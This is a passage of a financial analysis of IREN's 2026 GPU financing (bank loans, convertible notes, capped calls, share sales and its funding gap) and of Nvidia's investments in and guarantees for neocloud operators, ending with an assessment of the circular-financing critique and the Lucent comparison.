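In February 2026, IREN obtained commitments from Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan for a $3.6 billion loan to buy the GPUs that Microsoft will rent. MarketBeat's *IREN Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* describes it as a delayed-draw loan, so IREN borrows in stages and pays interest only on what it has drawn. The GPUs and Microsoft's promised rent secure the loan. IREN must repay everything within five years, so the lenders don't have to count on selling old GPUs. In February, IREN expected an interest rate below 6%, and the final rate was 6.0%.

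IREN pays a much higher interest rate to finance the GPUs at Mackenzie. Blue Owl (2026), an asset manager, announced on 28 August that its funds had co-led a $2.4 billion financing with PIMCO, a large bond investor. The rate is fixed at 9.0%. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised Blue Owl, half is a term loan and half is secured notes, and IREN can draw the money in stages as the hardware arrives. Fully drawn, the financing costs $216 million a year in interest, the same as the Microsoft loan, which is 50% larger.

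The interest rates differ mainly because of who pays the rent. The Energy Mag describes the customers behind the 9.0% debt as below investment grade. If lenders recovered 40% of their money after a default, and so lost 60%, three extra percentage points of interest would compensate them for a default rate about 5 percentage points higher each year (3% ÷ 60% = 5%). The GPUs offer limited protection, because AI developers are most likely to default when demand for computing is weak, which is also when used GPUs would sell for least.

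Credit quality explains only part of the difference. The Microsoft loan covers only 62% of the cost of the GPUs and related equipment, because Microsoft prepaid a third. The Mackenzie financing covers 90%, which leaves its lenders a much smaller cushion if the hardware loses value. IREN also arranged it six months later, when lending conditions may have changed.

The table shows the yearly interest per $100 of GPUs before IREN repays any of the debt. The last two rows are examples that assume the 9.0% rate at Mackenzie.

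| GPUs for | Borrowed | Rate | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $62 | 6.0% | $3.70 |
| Customers at Mackenzie | $90 | 9.0% | $8.10 |
| A weaker customer that prepays half | $50 | 9.0% | $4.50 |
| A weaker customer that prepays 90% | $10 | 9.0% | $0.90 |

A young AI company that pays half the GPU cost in advance is therefore almost as cheap for IREN to finance as Microsoft, and one that pays 90% is much cheaper. This helps explain why IREN advertises customer prepayments prominently.

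### How a 6% loan became an average of 3%

In February Daniel Roberts put the average interest cost of the Microsoft financing at "around 3%". He was counting Microsoft's advance as borrowing at zero interest:

($3.6 billion × 6% + $1.93 billion × 0%) ÷ $5.53 billion = 3.9%

The average falls over time because IREN starts repaying the loan early but keeps the whole advance for two years. If it repays the loan evenly, the average over five years is about 3.4%. If the loan's rate had been 5.5%, which was still possible when Roberts spoke, the average would have been 3.1%.

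The arithmetic behind the 3% figure is fair, but IREN still pays 6% on every dollar it borrows from the banks. The 3% figure also holds only if Microsoft asked for nothing in return for paying early. The advance saves IREN an average of about $81 million a year in interest, or 4% of Microsoft's rent. If Microsoft negotiated a rent more than 4% lower in exchange, borrowing the money would have been cheaper for IREN.

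The advance also makes the loan harder to repay later. In a full first year, Microsoft's rent should leave IREN about $1.6 billion after direct costs, compared with roughly $0.9 billion due on the loan if IREN repays it evenly. In the third year, the credits cut Microsoft's payments by a third, which would leave IREN about $1.0 billion to cover loan payments of $0.8 billion. A long outage could use up much of that margin.

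### The convertible notes of May 2026

Within days of the Nvidia announcement, IREN priced convertible notes that pay 1% interest and mature in December 2033. They convert into shares at about $73 each, 28% above IREN's closing share price on 7 May and slightly above Nvidia's exercise price of $70.

A $1,000 note pays $10 a year and converts into about 13.7 shares. If IREN's share price is $100, those shares are worth $1,370, so the holder converts. If the price is $50, the holder takes the $1,000 in cash when the note matures in 2033. For every $1 billion of notes, IREN must therefore either issue about 13.7 million shares, 3.8% of the number outstanding at the end of May, or repay $1 billion.

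Investors accepted 1% interest because they could convert the notes into IREN shares. At a discount rate of 9%, the interest and final repayment on a $1,000 note were worth only about $575 in May, so buyers were paying about $425 for the right to convert. IREN saved cash on interest by selling this option on its shares. Like Nvidia's option, it was valuable because IREN's share price moved so much, but unlike Nvidia, the noteholders paid cash upfront.

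The evidence that the Nvidia news helped the sale is circumstantial. IREN's shares rose after the announcement, and a higher share price usually means a higher conversion price. If the news raised the share price by 9%, in line with the after-hours gain Reuters reported, IREN would have promised about 1.2 million fewer shares for each $1 billion of notes. The news may also have made investors more willing to buy the notes so soon after IREN reported revenue a third below forecasts. But IREN had sold convertible notes before it had any agreement with Nvidia on shares or cloud services, so it could probably have sold some notes without the news.

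### How capped calls limit dilution

IREN has bought capped calls alongside its convertible notes. A capped call is an option on its own shares that a company buys from banks. It pays out when the share price rises above the conversion price, up to a set limit, and the company can use the gain to offset the new shares it owes noteholders.

Take $1 billion of notes with a conversion price of $73, and suppose IREN also buys a capped call with a limit of $110. The results at three share prices would be:

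| Share price when holders convert | Shares owed to noteholders | Value of the capped call | Net new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73 | 13.7 million | Nothing | 13.7 million |
| $100 | 13.7 million | $370 million | 10.0 million |
| $150 | 13.7 million | $507 million | 10.3 million |

The protection weakens above the limit because the payout stops growing while the cost of offsetting each share keeps rising. If the shares never rise above $73, the capped call pays nothing and IREN loses what it paid for it.

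These contracts can also affect reported profits long before noteholders convert. MarketBeat lists unrealized losses on capped calls and prepaid forwards, another type of contract on IREN's shares, among items that totaled $219.4 million in the last quarter of 2025. The total also includes the cost of persuading some holders of older notes, due in 2029 and 2030, to convert to shares early. Those conversions reduced IREN's debt but also shrank existing shareholders' stakes in the company.

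### Selling new shares

In March 2026 IREN announced a program to sell up to $6 billion of new shares. Such a program lets a company sell shares gradually on the stock exchange instead of all at once. The company pays no interest and never has to repay the money, but it has to accept the market price on the day of each sale.

The program's limit happens to equal the funding gap IREN reported for the end of September. The next table shows what raising $6 billion would involve at different share prices, based on the 357 million shares outstanding at the end of May.

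| Share price | New shares needed | New shareholders' part of IREN |
|---|---|---|
| $70, Nvidia's exercise price | 86 million | 19% |
| $56.85, 7 May | 106 million | 23% |
| $21.64, 6 November | 277 million | 44% |
| $15, about the early December price | 400 million | 53% |

At $15 a share, IREN's market value would be about $5.4 billion, less than the amount it needed. It could not realistically raise the money through share sales alone, because offering that many shares would push the price down further. Timing the sales is also hard because the share price is volatile. Cape Fear Advisors counted moves of 8% or more on ten of the 18 trading days from 14 October.

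### The $6 billion gap

IREN invested $5.1 billion from July to September 2026. It plans to spend another $15 billion by the end of its fiscal year in June 2027, which would bring the year's total to about $20 billion, 28 times its revenue in the previous year. If it spends the $15 billion evenly, the $9 billion it already has will last until about mid-March.

IREN reported $14 billion of cash, committed loans and prepayments at the end of June. The $9 billion is close to that amount minus the quarter's spending, so IREN probably added little new funding during the quarter. Its cash fell from $5.90 billion to $3.52 billion, covering a little under half of the quarter's investment. Most of the rest must have come from loans and customers.

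Borrowing more may also have become harder. In the headline of its October *IREN Ltd Analysis*, Morningstar warned of "a tougher credit environment" for IREN's next financing. The day after IREN announced its November results, Ehsan contrasted the 90% prepayment with the company's shrinking cash and growing debt.

The gap mainly threatens IREN's plans for later in 2027, because IREN already has funding for its $4 billion ARR target, subject to conditions in its 5 November filing. EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) still relied on that filing on 4 December, which weakly suggests that IREN had not announced a large new financing since.

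### What a low share price changes

The fall in IREN's shares does not directly affect the loans it has already signed. IREN can keep drawing on them as long as it meets their conditions, and their interest rates do not depend on its share price. New lenders may be more cautious, because a company with a low market value is less able to raise money if a project goes wrong.

Customers have also kept paying in advance. IREN announced the 90% advance on a day when its shares closed at about $18, and the shares rose 20% the next day. In November, customers seemed to care more about getting scarce GPUs than about IREN's share price, but they could still become reluctant to pay years in advance if they began to doubt that IREN would survive.

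New convertible notes would be much more expensive. At a share price of $15 and the same 28% premium, the conversion price would be about $19, so IREN would have to promise 52 million shares for each $1 billion instead of 13.7 million. The existing notes have also become more of a burden, because IREN will have to repay them in cash or refinance them unless its shares reach $73 by December 2033. From $15, that would require a rise of about 25% a year.

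Both of IREN's large GPU financings pay for equipment, not buildings, and so do the recent prepayments, as IREN describes them. Building the halls for the first 200 megawatts of IT load at Sweetwater would cost $2.8–3.2 billion, assuming the same cost per megawatt as Microsoft's halls. IREN could try to borrow against the Sweetwater halls, but they will earn no rent until late 2027 at the earliest. Much of the money will probably have to come from cash, convertible notes or share sales, and a low share price makes the last two much more expensive.

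Nvidia's purchase right brings in cash only if Nvidia exercises it, so it can't help fund the buildout while the shares are below the $70 exercise price. Even at a higher share price, the part that had vested by November, assuming linear vesting, would have covered only about 2% of the funding gap. The full $2.1 billion would cover 35%.

IREN could build more slowly, which wouldn't require any investors. At $40 million per megawatt, $6 billion would buy GPUs for 150 megawatts of IT load, about 30% of what IREN plans to add in 2027. It hasn't ordered all of those GPUs yet, so it can still postpone some without breaking a purchase contract. That would protect its cash, but IREN would miss rents that were still rising in November.

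## Nvidia's deals with other data-center operators in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's partnership with IREN did little to close the $6 billion gap in IREN's funding, because Nvidia announced no cash payment for shares. CoreWeave and Nebius, two competing neoclouds, each received $2 billion from Nvidia in early 2026, along with plans for more than 5 gigawatts. Nvidia also helped some operators without buying shares. In its largest such deal, it promised to cover up to $105 billion of rent on a campus in Ohio if OpenAI failed to pay.

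### CoreWeave: $2 billion for shares below the market price

CoreWeave was founded in 2017 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in March 2025. On 26 January 2026, it announced that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in its Class A shares at $87.20 each (CoreWeave, 2026). Nvidia bought 22,935,780 shares in a private placement (Davis Polk, *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*).

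CoreWeave's shares had closed at $92.98 on the previous trading day, so Nvidia paid 6% less than the market price, a discount worth about $133 million. On the news, the shares rose about 9% before the market opened, according to Barchart. At that price, Nvidia's new shares were worth over $300 million more than it had paid. The purchase increased Nvidia's stake from about 6.3% to 11.5%, according to a regulatory filing cited in *NVIDIA Tops CoreWeave Stake with $2 Billion* (Jander, 2026).

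Nvidia and CoreWeave aim to speed up construction of more than 5 gigawatts of AI factories by 2030. Their wording is nearly as loose as in the IREN announcement. They "intend" to do the work, and CoreWeave warns that it depends on further agreements that the companies may never complete. But the plan has a date, which IREN's lacks, and it lets CoreWeave use Nvidia's financial strength to obtain land, power and "shell", the industry's word for a building without computers.

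Nvidia is also a customer of CoreWeave. Barchart reports that Nvidia agreed to buy more than $6 billion of services through 2032. Under the terms CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025, however, Nvidia only has to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else.

Suppose the agreement covers a site with 10,000 GPUs, and CoreWeave rents out 8,000 of them at $3 an hour each. If Nvidia had to rent the other 2,000 at the same price, it would pay about $53 million a year. CoreWeave's lenders could then count on rent for every GPU. Nvidia would pay most when demand for computing was weak, which is also when its own GPU sales would probably be falling. Nvidia's payments to IREN don't depend on demand in this way, because Nvidia is renting the halls at Childress for its own research.

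### Nebius: payment now, shares later

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, emerged from the Russian internet company Yandex after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2026 Nvidia paid it about $2 billion for pre-funded warrants (Morgan Lewis, 2026). A pre-funded warrant lets an investor pay almost the whole price of the shares at once and collect them later for a token amount.

The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026) reports that Nvidia can buy 21,065,936 shares at an exercise price of $0.0001 each, or about $2,100 in total. Nebius, unlike IREN, has already received Nvidia's $2 billion.

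The amount Nvidia really paid per share follows from the total:

$2 billion ÷ 21,065,936 shares = about $94.94 per share

Nebius's shares were up 15% at $110.82 on the morning of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026). They must have closed at about $96 the day before, so Nvidia's discount was 1–2%. In return, Nvidia agreed not to sell the warrants or the shares for six months. That restriction would have ended around mid-September, before the sharp fall in AI shares in November.

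Nebius also aims to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030. The technical help it will receive is easier to identify than IREN's. *Nebius surges 16% after securing $2 billion investment from Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) lists design materials and reviews, early hardware samples, help starting up new systems, and regular technical meetings. Early samples would also be useful to IREN, which is designing Sweetwater for GPUs it doesn't yet have.

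Together, the three plans come to about 15 gigawatts. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said it expected all its neocloud partners to have a combined 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. If neoclouds kept adding 5 gigawatts a year, they could build 15 gigawatts in three years, so the total is plausible for the industry. IREN's part is harder to believe because the company plans to add less than 1 gigawatt in 2027.

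### Applied Digital and Firmus: smaller stakes

Some of Nvidia's stakes are much smaller. In November 2025 it disclosed holdings of $177 million in Applied Digital, which builds data centers, and $3.3 billion in CoreWeave, according to Fortune (2025). These are market values from a Form 13F, a quarterly list of an investor's American shares. The form doesn't show what the investor paid, so we can't tell from it whether Nvidia got a discount.

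In October 2026, Firmus, a private Australian AI cloud company, canceled a stock-market listing in which it had hoped to raise up to $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. Large investors had balked at the price. Nvidia, already a shareholder, was then discussing a further investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to reporting by The Information summarized in *Huang* (Dina, 2026).

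The Firmus talks show that Nvidia was willing to consider a new investment in a neocloud that was struggling to raise money and had just been turned down by other investors. Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares doesn't offer IREN that kind of support.

### SB Energy: a $105 billion guarantee

In August 2026, Nvidia made its largest commitment to any data-center project when it agreed to guarantee payments connected with PORTS-Pike, a campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. The commitment involves no shares. OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts at the campus for 20 years.

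A developer has to borrow heavily to build a campus of this size, and its lenders want to know that the tenant will keep paying. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia has to cover the obligations it has guaranteed, up to $105 billion in total, so SB Energy can borrow against Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's. Nvidia pays nothing otherwise, and its exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes comments by Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, who estimated that each generation of hardware at the site could bring in $150–200 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, $150 billion of sales would yield about $112 billion in gross profit, slightly more than the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantee. But if OpenAI defaulted before filling the campus,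 Nvidia could lose many of those sales and have to pay the rent as well.

The guarantee takes effect in phases as data centers become ready for service, and Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia has made similar but much smaller promises to neoclouds. In July 2026 its maximum exposure to their data-center leases was $3.5 billion.

Nvidia has also signed its own leases of about 15 years, which it expects to pass on to other companies. In other agreements, it sells hardware to an AI cloud company and, if certain conditions are met, takes a share of what that company earns from customers. Hudson Labs reports that Nvidia has begun promising to buy capacity its cloud partners can't sell, so the CoreWeave agreement is no longer the only one of its kind.

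Daniel Roberts may have had similar arrangements in mind in May when he told investors that IREN and Nvidia were discussing "other support mechanisms". A lease guarantee would be of limited use to IREN, which builds on its own sites and has no landlord. A promise to buy unsold capacity would be more useful, because IREN could show it to lenders before finding customers for Sweetwater and might then be able to borrow for the buildings as well as the GPUs. IREN's August account of its funding included no such promise.

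### The deals compared

The price column compares Nvidia's price per share with the last market price before each announcement, except for IREN, where it uses the closing price on the day of the announcement.

| Operator | Nvidia's commitment | Price against the market | Main condition | Power aim | Nvidia's other role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, January 2026 | $2 billion paid for shares | 6% below | None announced | Over 5 GW by 2030 | Buyer of unsold capacity |
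| Nebius, March 2026 | $2 billion paid for pre-funded warrants | 1–2% below | No sale for six months | Over 5 GW by the end of 2030 | Technical adviser |
| IREN, May 2026 | No announced payment, right to invest $2.1 billion | 23% above | Right vests as IREN deploys GPUs | Up to 5 GW, no date | Customer for $3.4 billion of computing |
| Applied Digital, November 2025 | Stake then worth $177 million | Not disclosed in the 13F | None in the 13F | None in the 13F | Not known |
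| Firmus, October 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars under discussion | No market price | Still in talks | Not reported | Existing shareholder |
| SB Energy, August 2026 | Guarantee of up to $105 billion | No shares involved | Data centers ready for service | 4.25 GW | Guarantor of OpenAI's leases |

The prices in the table make IREN's deal look better than it was, because Nvidia has no obligation to buy the shares at $70 each. It is fairer to compare the value each company gave up with the cash it received. CoreWeave gave Nvidia a discount of about $133 million and Nebius gave one of about $30 million, and each received $2 billion. IREN gave Nvidia a right worth up to $1.07 billion, based on the estimate for May, and no payment for it has been announced.

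IREN did get a $3.4 billion cloud contract from Nvidia in the same week, and it probably granted the share purchase right partly in exchange for that contract. But CoreWeave and Nebius had $2 billion to spend on land and buildings regardless of how their shares performed afterward.

### Why IREN received no cash for shares

IREN and Nvidia haven't explained why they chose an option instead of a share purchase. IREN's size doesn't appear to be the reason, because a $2 billion investment would have given Nvidia a smaller stake than the 11.5% it holds in CoreWeave. At the 6% discount CoreWeave gave, Nvidia would have paid about $53 per IREN share and received 37.5 million shares, or 9.5% of the company.

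IREN's lack of experience is a better explanation. When it signed with Nvidia, it still earned most of its revenue from Bitcoin and had not yet delivered any of Microsoft's four buildings, while CoreWeave's whole business was already AI computing. The vesting condition fits this explanation well, and the announced terms of Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave and Nebius include no comparable condition. But Nvidia could have protected itself against slow construction alone by paying for ordinary shares in stages as each hall opened. An option also protects it against a fall in the share price.

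Nvidia had good reason to want that protection because IREN's share price had swung widely. If Nvidia had bought the shares at $53 instead of holding an option, it would have lost more than $1.4 billion by early December.

IREN may also have preferred an option. In May it could still raise money on good terms from other investors, and a company that expects its shares to rise has little reason to sell them to a partner at a discount. If Nvidia later paid $70 a share, IREN would issue 30 million shares instead of 37.5 million and receive slightly more money. That choice would have looked sensible in May, but by November IREN would probably have been better off with the cash.

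The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia strategic partnership with IREN targets 5G Watts AI infrastructure buildout* offers a more technical reason, arguing that options expose Nvidia's balance sheet to less volatility than shares would. That is partly right. Nvidia would generally have to revalue such an option in its accounts too, but less money is at stake. On the earlier estimates, the right lost about $0.9 billion in value between May and December, compared with more than $1.4 billion for the shares. Either amount is small for a company that earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, so accounting is unlikely to have determined Nvidia's choice.

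Regulation is the least convincing explanation. A merger review can delay a large share purchase, but Nvidia had already bought its CoreWeave shares by the time the two companies announced the deal. It paid Nebius in advance for shares it could collect later. Nvidia could have paid IREN the same way and waited for any approvals before taking the shares.

The difference probably reflects Nvidia's caution about IREN in particular, partly because of IREN's short record in AI and its volatile share price. Nvidia was otherwise spending freely. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026. The full $2.1 billion for IREN would have been less than 4% of that.

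### Nvidia's $109.7 billion of investments

Nvidia's investments in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). Publicly traded shares made up $44.2 billion, and holdings in mostly private companies made up the other $65.5 billion. Dina's *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (2026) reported that the total had been $99 billion in July, fourteen times as much as a year earlier.

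Data-center operators account for only a small part of this. By July, Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest a little over $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers, according to The Information. That sum overstates the commitment if it includes all $2.1 billion for IREN, because Nvidia can still choose not to buy those shares. Nvidia says its investments focus on "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". Frontier labs develop the most advanced AI models, and Nvidia has invested in two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic.

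The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a far larger figure and compares Nvidia to a central bank for the companies that widen its market. Up to $164.5 billion of that total consists of guarantees and other commitments, almost certainly including the $105 billion guarantee in Ohio. If so, nearly two-thirds of the commitments support rent owed by OpenAI, which is an AI developer, not a neocloud. The total is also a maximum, which Nvidia would have to pay in full only if every tenant defaulted and every partner failed to sell its capacity.

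Nvidia says it provides this support because many AI companies are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit ratings allow. They could sell more computing if they had more sites, but landlords and lenders don't trust them to pay for 15 or 20 years. Landlords and lenders do trust Nvidia, so it lends these companies its credit. Kress said in August that Nvidia would concentrate on exceptional sites where lasting demand could support several generations of its hardware.

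IREN has the large sites, but it lacks a single tenant like OpenAI that is ready to take gigawatts for decades.

#### After the fall in AI shares

The October total excludes Nvidia's losses in November, when AI shares fell sharply, and its next balance sheet will cover the end of January 2027. Each 10% fall in its listed holdings would cost Nvidia about $4.4 billion, or 7% of its profit for the August–October quarter. It could easily absorb such losses, even if several of the companies lost half their value.

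For the two $2 billion investments, Nvidia loses money on its purchase when CoreWeave trades below $87.20 or Nebius below about $95.

Losses on private companies take longer to appear. Accounting rules generally let Nvidia carry such holdings at cost until a new share sale or an impairment, so a private neocloud whose prospects had worsened might stay at its old value for months. The first signs of weakness appeared in the October quarter, when Nvidia's shareholdings produced a net gain of $1.8 billion despite a loss of about $1 billion on its private holdings.

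Nvidia's investments increased by nearly $11 billion from July to October. Gains account for less than $2 billion of that, so most of the rest must have been new money.

#### New management

As interim chief executive, Kress now has more say over such investments. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia when it signed the IREN deal, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after what the company's chairman called personal behavior inconsistent with its code of conduct. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, concludes that Nvidia can operate without its founder but has yet to show who will set its long-term direction.

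On that call, Kress called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority" and promised capital to suppliers that need it. She was more cautious about customers' data centers, saying it took a lot of work to establish whether they were the right investments. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov he expected her to continue Huang's strategy with "a little more conservatism".

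The guarantees kept growing. Kress put the total at $118 billion, including $105 billion for the Ohio campus. The other $13 billion compares with the $3.5 billion of neocloud leases in July, though it may include other kinds of guarantee.

A more conservative policy wouldn't undo the agreements Nvidia has signed with IREN, but managers who didn't negotiate the original deal would have to approve any further guarantee or investment.

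### Competition concerns

Nvidia's investments could harm competition if they led operators to reject other companies' chips, or if Nvidia gave scarce GPUs first to the companies it partly owns. In June 2024, France's competition authority expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in AI cloud providers, naming CoreWeave as an example. After reports of an American antitrust inquiry the same year, Nvidia said that it won business on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them best. The French opinion and Nvidia's reply came before the $2 billion investments and the guarantees of 2026.

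Some evidence supports Nvidia's argument. Jander notes that CoreWeave's customers contractually require it to use Nvidia's GPUs, so CoreWeave would have to buy them even if Nvidia owned none of its shares. IREN has also ordered GPUs from AMD.

The Ohio campus is harder to defend on those grounds. OpenAI's leases run for 20 years, enough time for several generations of hardware, and the guarantee comes with near-exclusive use of Nvidia's systems. AMD could design a better chip in 2030 and still be unable to sell it for use in most of the 4.25-gigawatt site. To compete for the next such site, AMD might have to offer a comparable guarantee, which few chipmakers could afford.

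Nvidia has a limited incentive to favor companies it partly owns. It told investors in August that it couldn't make enough GPUs to meet demand, so it has to choose which customers to supply first. If CoreWeave earned an extra $100 million because it got its GPUs early, Nvidia's stake would give it at most about $11.5 million of that. Nvidia would earn the same from selling the GPUs whoever bought them. Agreements that give Nvidia a share of a cloud company's revenue could strengthen the incentive, depending on how large the share is.

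Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares would add little to this incentive unless the share price came close to $70. IREN's shareholders might then welcome preferential treatment, but a competitor waiting for the same GPUs would have grounds to complain.

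## The dispute over circular financing

Nvidia's investments and guarantees also make it unclear how many chips its customers could buy without its help. Critics call these arrangements circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or buys from a customer that buys the supplier's products. IREN's deal fits the definition because Nvidia will rent computers from IREN that are built around Nvidia's own chips. But only about a third of the rent is likely to return to Nvidia, and five-sixths of IREN's backlog comes from other customers. It is harder to tell how many of those customers also depend on Nvidia's money.

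### The charge

The full argument has four steps:

1. Nvidia funds a customer or pays it for services.
2. The customer buys Nvidia's chips.
3. Nvidia's reported sales therefore overstate how much computing outside users want.
4. If confidence fell, losses would spread from one linked company to the next.

Companies often buy from each other without harm. An electricity company may buy trucks from a manufacturer that it supplies with power, and both sales are real. The arrangement becomes worrying if the customer couldn't have bought the goods without the supplier's money, or if people outside the circle don't pay enough to keep it going.

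IREN would have bought GPUs without Nvidia's money. It placed about $10.9 billion of large GPU orders between November 2025 and May 2026, and only the last $1.6 billion, or 15%, was for its contract with Nvidia. It placed the rest before Nvidia had agreed to rent anything from it.

### Where the money goes

| Payment | Amount | Timing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to IREN, as rent | $3.4 billion | Five years from early 2027 | Purchase of a service |
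| Lenders to IREN | About $1.4 billion, if IREN borrows 90% of the hardware price | Not yet agreed in November 2026 | Loan |
| IREN to Dell | $1.6 billion | Over about a year, within 30 days of each shipment | Ordinary purchase |
| Dell to Nvidia | About $1.1 billion, if Nvidia gets 70% of Dell's price | Around when Dell builds the servers | Ordinary purchase |
| Nvidia to IREN, for shares | Nothing yet, up to $2.1 billion | By about May 2031, if Nvidia chooses | Possible investment |

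None of these payments is a loan from Nvidia to IREN, although Nvidia's promise to pay rent should help IREN borrow from others.

Nvidia's position looks more like a borrower's. A company that sells its office building and rents it back gets cash at once and returns it gradually as rent. Similarly, Nvidia would receive about $1.1 billion through Dell near the start, then pay IREN $680 million a year. After about 20 months of full rent, it would have paid out as much as it had received. By the end of the contract, it would have paid out $2.3 billion more than it received, partly because the rent also covers power, staff and buildings. On these figures, 33% of what Nvidia pays IREN comes back to it through chip sales. If Nvidia received 90% of Dell's price, the share would be 42%.

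The critics' argument about timing is stronger. Nvidia can record the $1.1 billion of sales within a few quarters but will spread the rent expense over five years. At its gross margin of about 75%, the sales would add roughly $840 million to its gross profit near the start, more than a year's rent. If Nvidia signed a growing number of such contracts, they would raise its reported profit during the growth and reduce it later.

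Investors also can't infer anything about outside demand from these sales, because Nvidia will use the chips itself, so the charge of overstated demand is correct for this contract. But the $1.1 billion in sales is only about 1% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for August to October 2026. Nvidia's cloud agreements with all providers came to $27 billion in January. If a third of that also returned to Nvidia as chip sales, the total would be about $9 billion, or 2% of annual data-center revenue at the latest quarter's pace.

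The purchase right complicates the claim that Nvidia is funding IREN, because it transfers value from IREN to Nvidia. Greg Collins, who specializes in circular financing, reports in Cape Fear Advisors' *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In* (2026) that IREN added the value of the shares to the cost of its machines. Under that accounting, the right is in effect part of the price IREN pays for GPUs and would not reduce its revenue from Nvidia.

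### How much of IREN's demand is independent of Nvidia

Nvidia accounts for $3.4 billion of IREN's $20.3 billion backlog, or 17%, and that percentage is falling. According to EconoTimes, the backlog grew by 22% in the latest quarter, which implies it was about $16.6 billion before. Nvidia's part didn't change, so the rest grew from $13.2 billion to $16.9 billion, or by 28%.

Nvidia has also invested in some of IREN's other customers. In July 2026 IREN announced $2.8 billion of new contracts with AI developers. Its customers included the AI search company Perplexity and the robot maker Figure AI, according to 赵 in *Iren、Hut、Nebius全线大涨，英伟达带头砸钱，科技巨头大单涌向“AI云*. Nvidia has invested in both, and in Poolside, IREN's first GPU customer.

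AI developers, laboratories and sales partners make up 36% of the backlog. Adding Nvidia's own 17% gives 53%, the most that could come from Nvidia and smaller companies it might have funded. The true share must be much lower, because these developers raise money from many investors. If Nvidia supplied a tenth of a company's capital, it would make little sense to count all of that company's rent as Nvidia's money.

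Microsoft accounts for the other 47%. It doesn't need Nvidia's money, and it wants the Childress halls for frontier models. But it also rents computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Nvidia has invested, so some of Nvidia's money may reach Microsoft indirectly. IREN has more protection with Microsoft than with a young AI company, because Microsoft owes the rent even if its own customers stop paying.

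### The comparison with Lucent

The precedent critics cite most often is Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. In the late 1990s, Lucent and its competitors lent money to new phone companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. If Lucent lent a customer $100 million to buy switches, it could record $100 million in sales immediately, but it would get the cash only if the customer later repaid the loan.

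By September 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to 24% of its yearly revenue. One borrower was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices and had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. In 2009 an American appeals court upheld a finding that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, to increase Lucent's revenue. Lucent's shares lost more than 95% of their value between 1999 and 2002.

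In 2025, James Chanos, an investor known for betting on falling share prices, compared Nvidia with Lucent, arguing that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they could order its chips. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, went further and argued that real end demand was tiny and that suppliers had funded almost all the customers. They may be right, though both can profit if AI shares fall.

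IO Fund, an investment firm led by the analyst Beth Kindig, explains in *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* that neoclouds attract this criticism because they lack the cash and cash flow of the largest technology companies and so turn to unusual and circular financing. The first part of that description fits IREN, which has quarterly losses and a $6 billion funding gap.

The comparison with Lucent is weakest for the Dell order. Dell pays Nvidia for the chips early, so Nvidia doesn't wait years for IREN to repay it. If IREN failed, its lenders would bear most of the loss on the hardware. Nvidia also has little reason to push chips on IREN early, because it couldn't make enough of them in 2026 to meet demand.

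Nvidia's guarantees are much closer to what Lucent did. They reached $118 billion in November 2026, mostly for rent that OpenAI will owe in Ohio. That is 25% of Nvidia's yearly revenue at its latest pace, almost the same proportion as Lucent's commitments in 2000. Nvidia can afford them far more easily, since they equal less than two quarters of its profit, while Lucent had committed several years of its profit. The guarantees cover up to 20 years of rent, so Nvidia would be unlikely to have to pay the full amount at once.

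GPUs lose much of their value within a few years, which strengthens the critics' case. Much of the fiber-optic cable that phone companies laid around 2000 was unused for years but still worked when demand caught up. GPU owners can't wait as long for customers.

### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia answered its critics in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said it didn't rely on lending to customers to increase its sales, that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their money from sources other than Nvidia.

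The claim about size has become harder to defend. Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026. Its revenue was $212 billion in the last six of those months alone, so the investments equaled at most 27% of nine-month revenue, and probably about a fifth. They could explain roughly that share of sales only if the companies had immediately spent every dollar on Nvidia's chips. The companies also had to pay for staff, rent and other suppliers, so the real share must be well below that.

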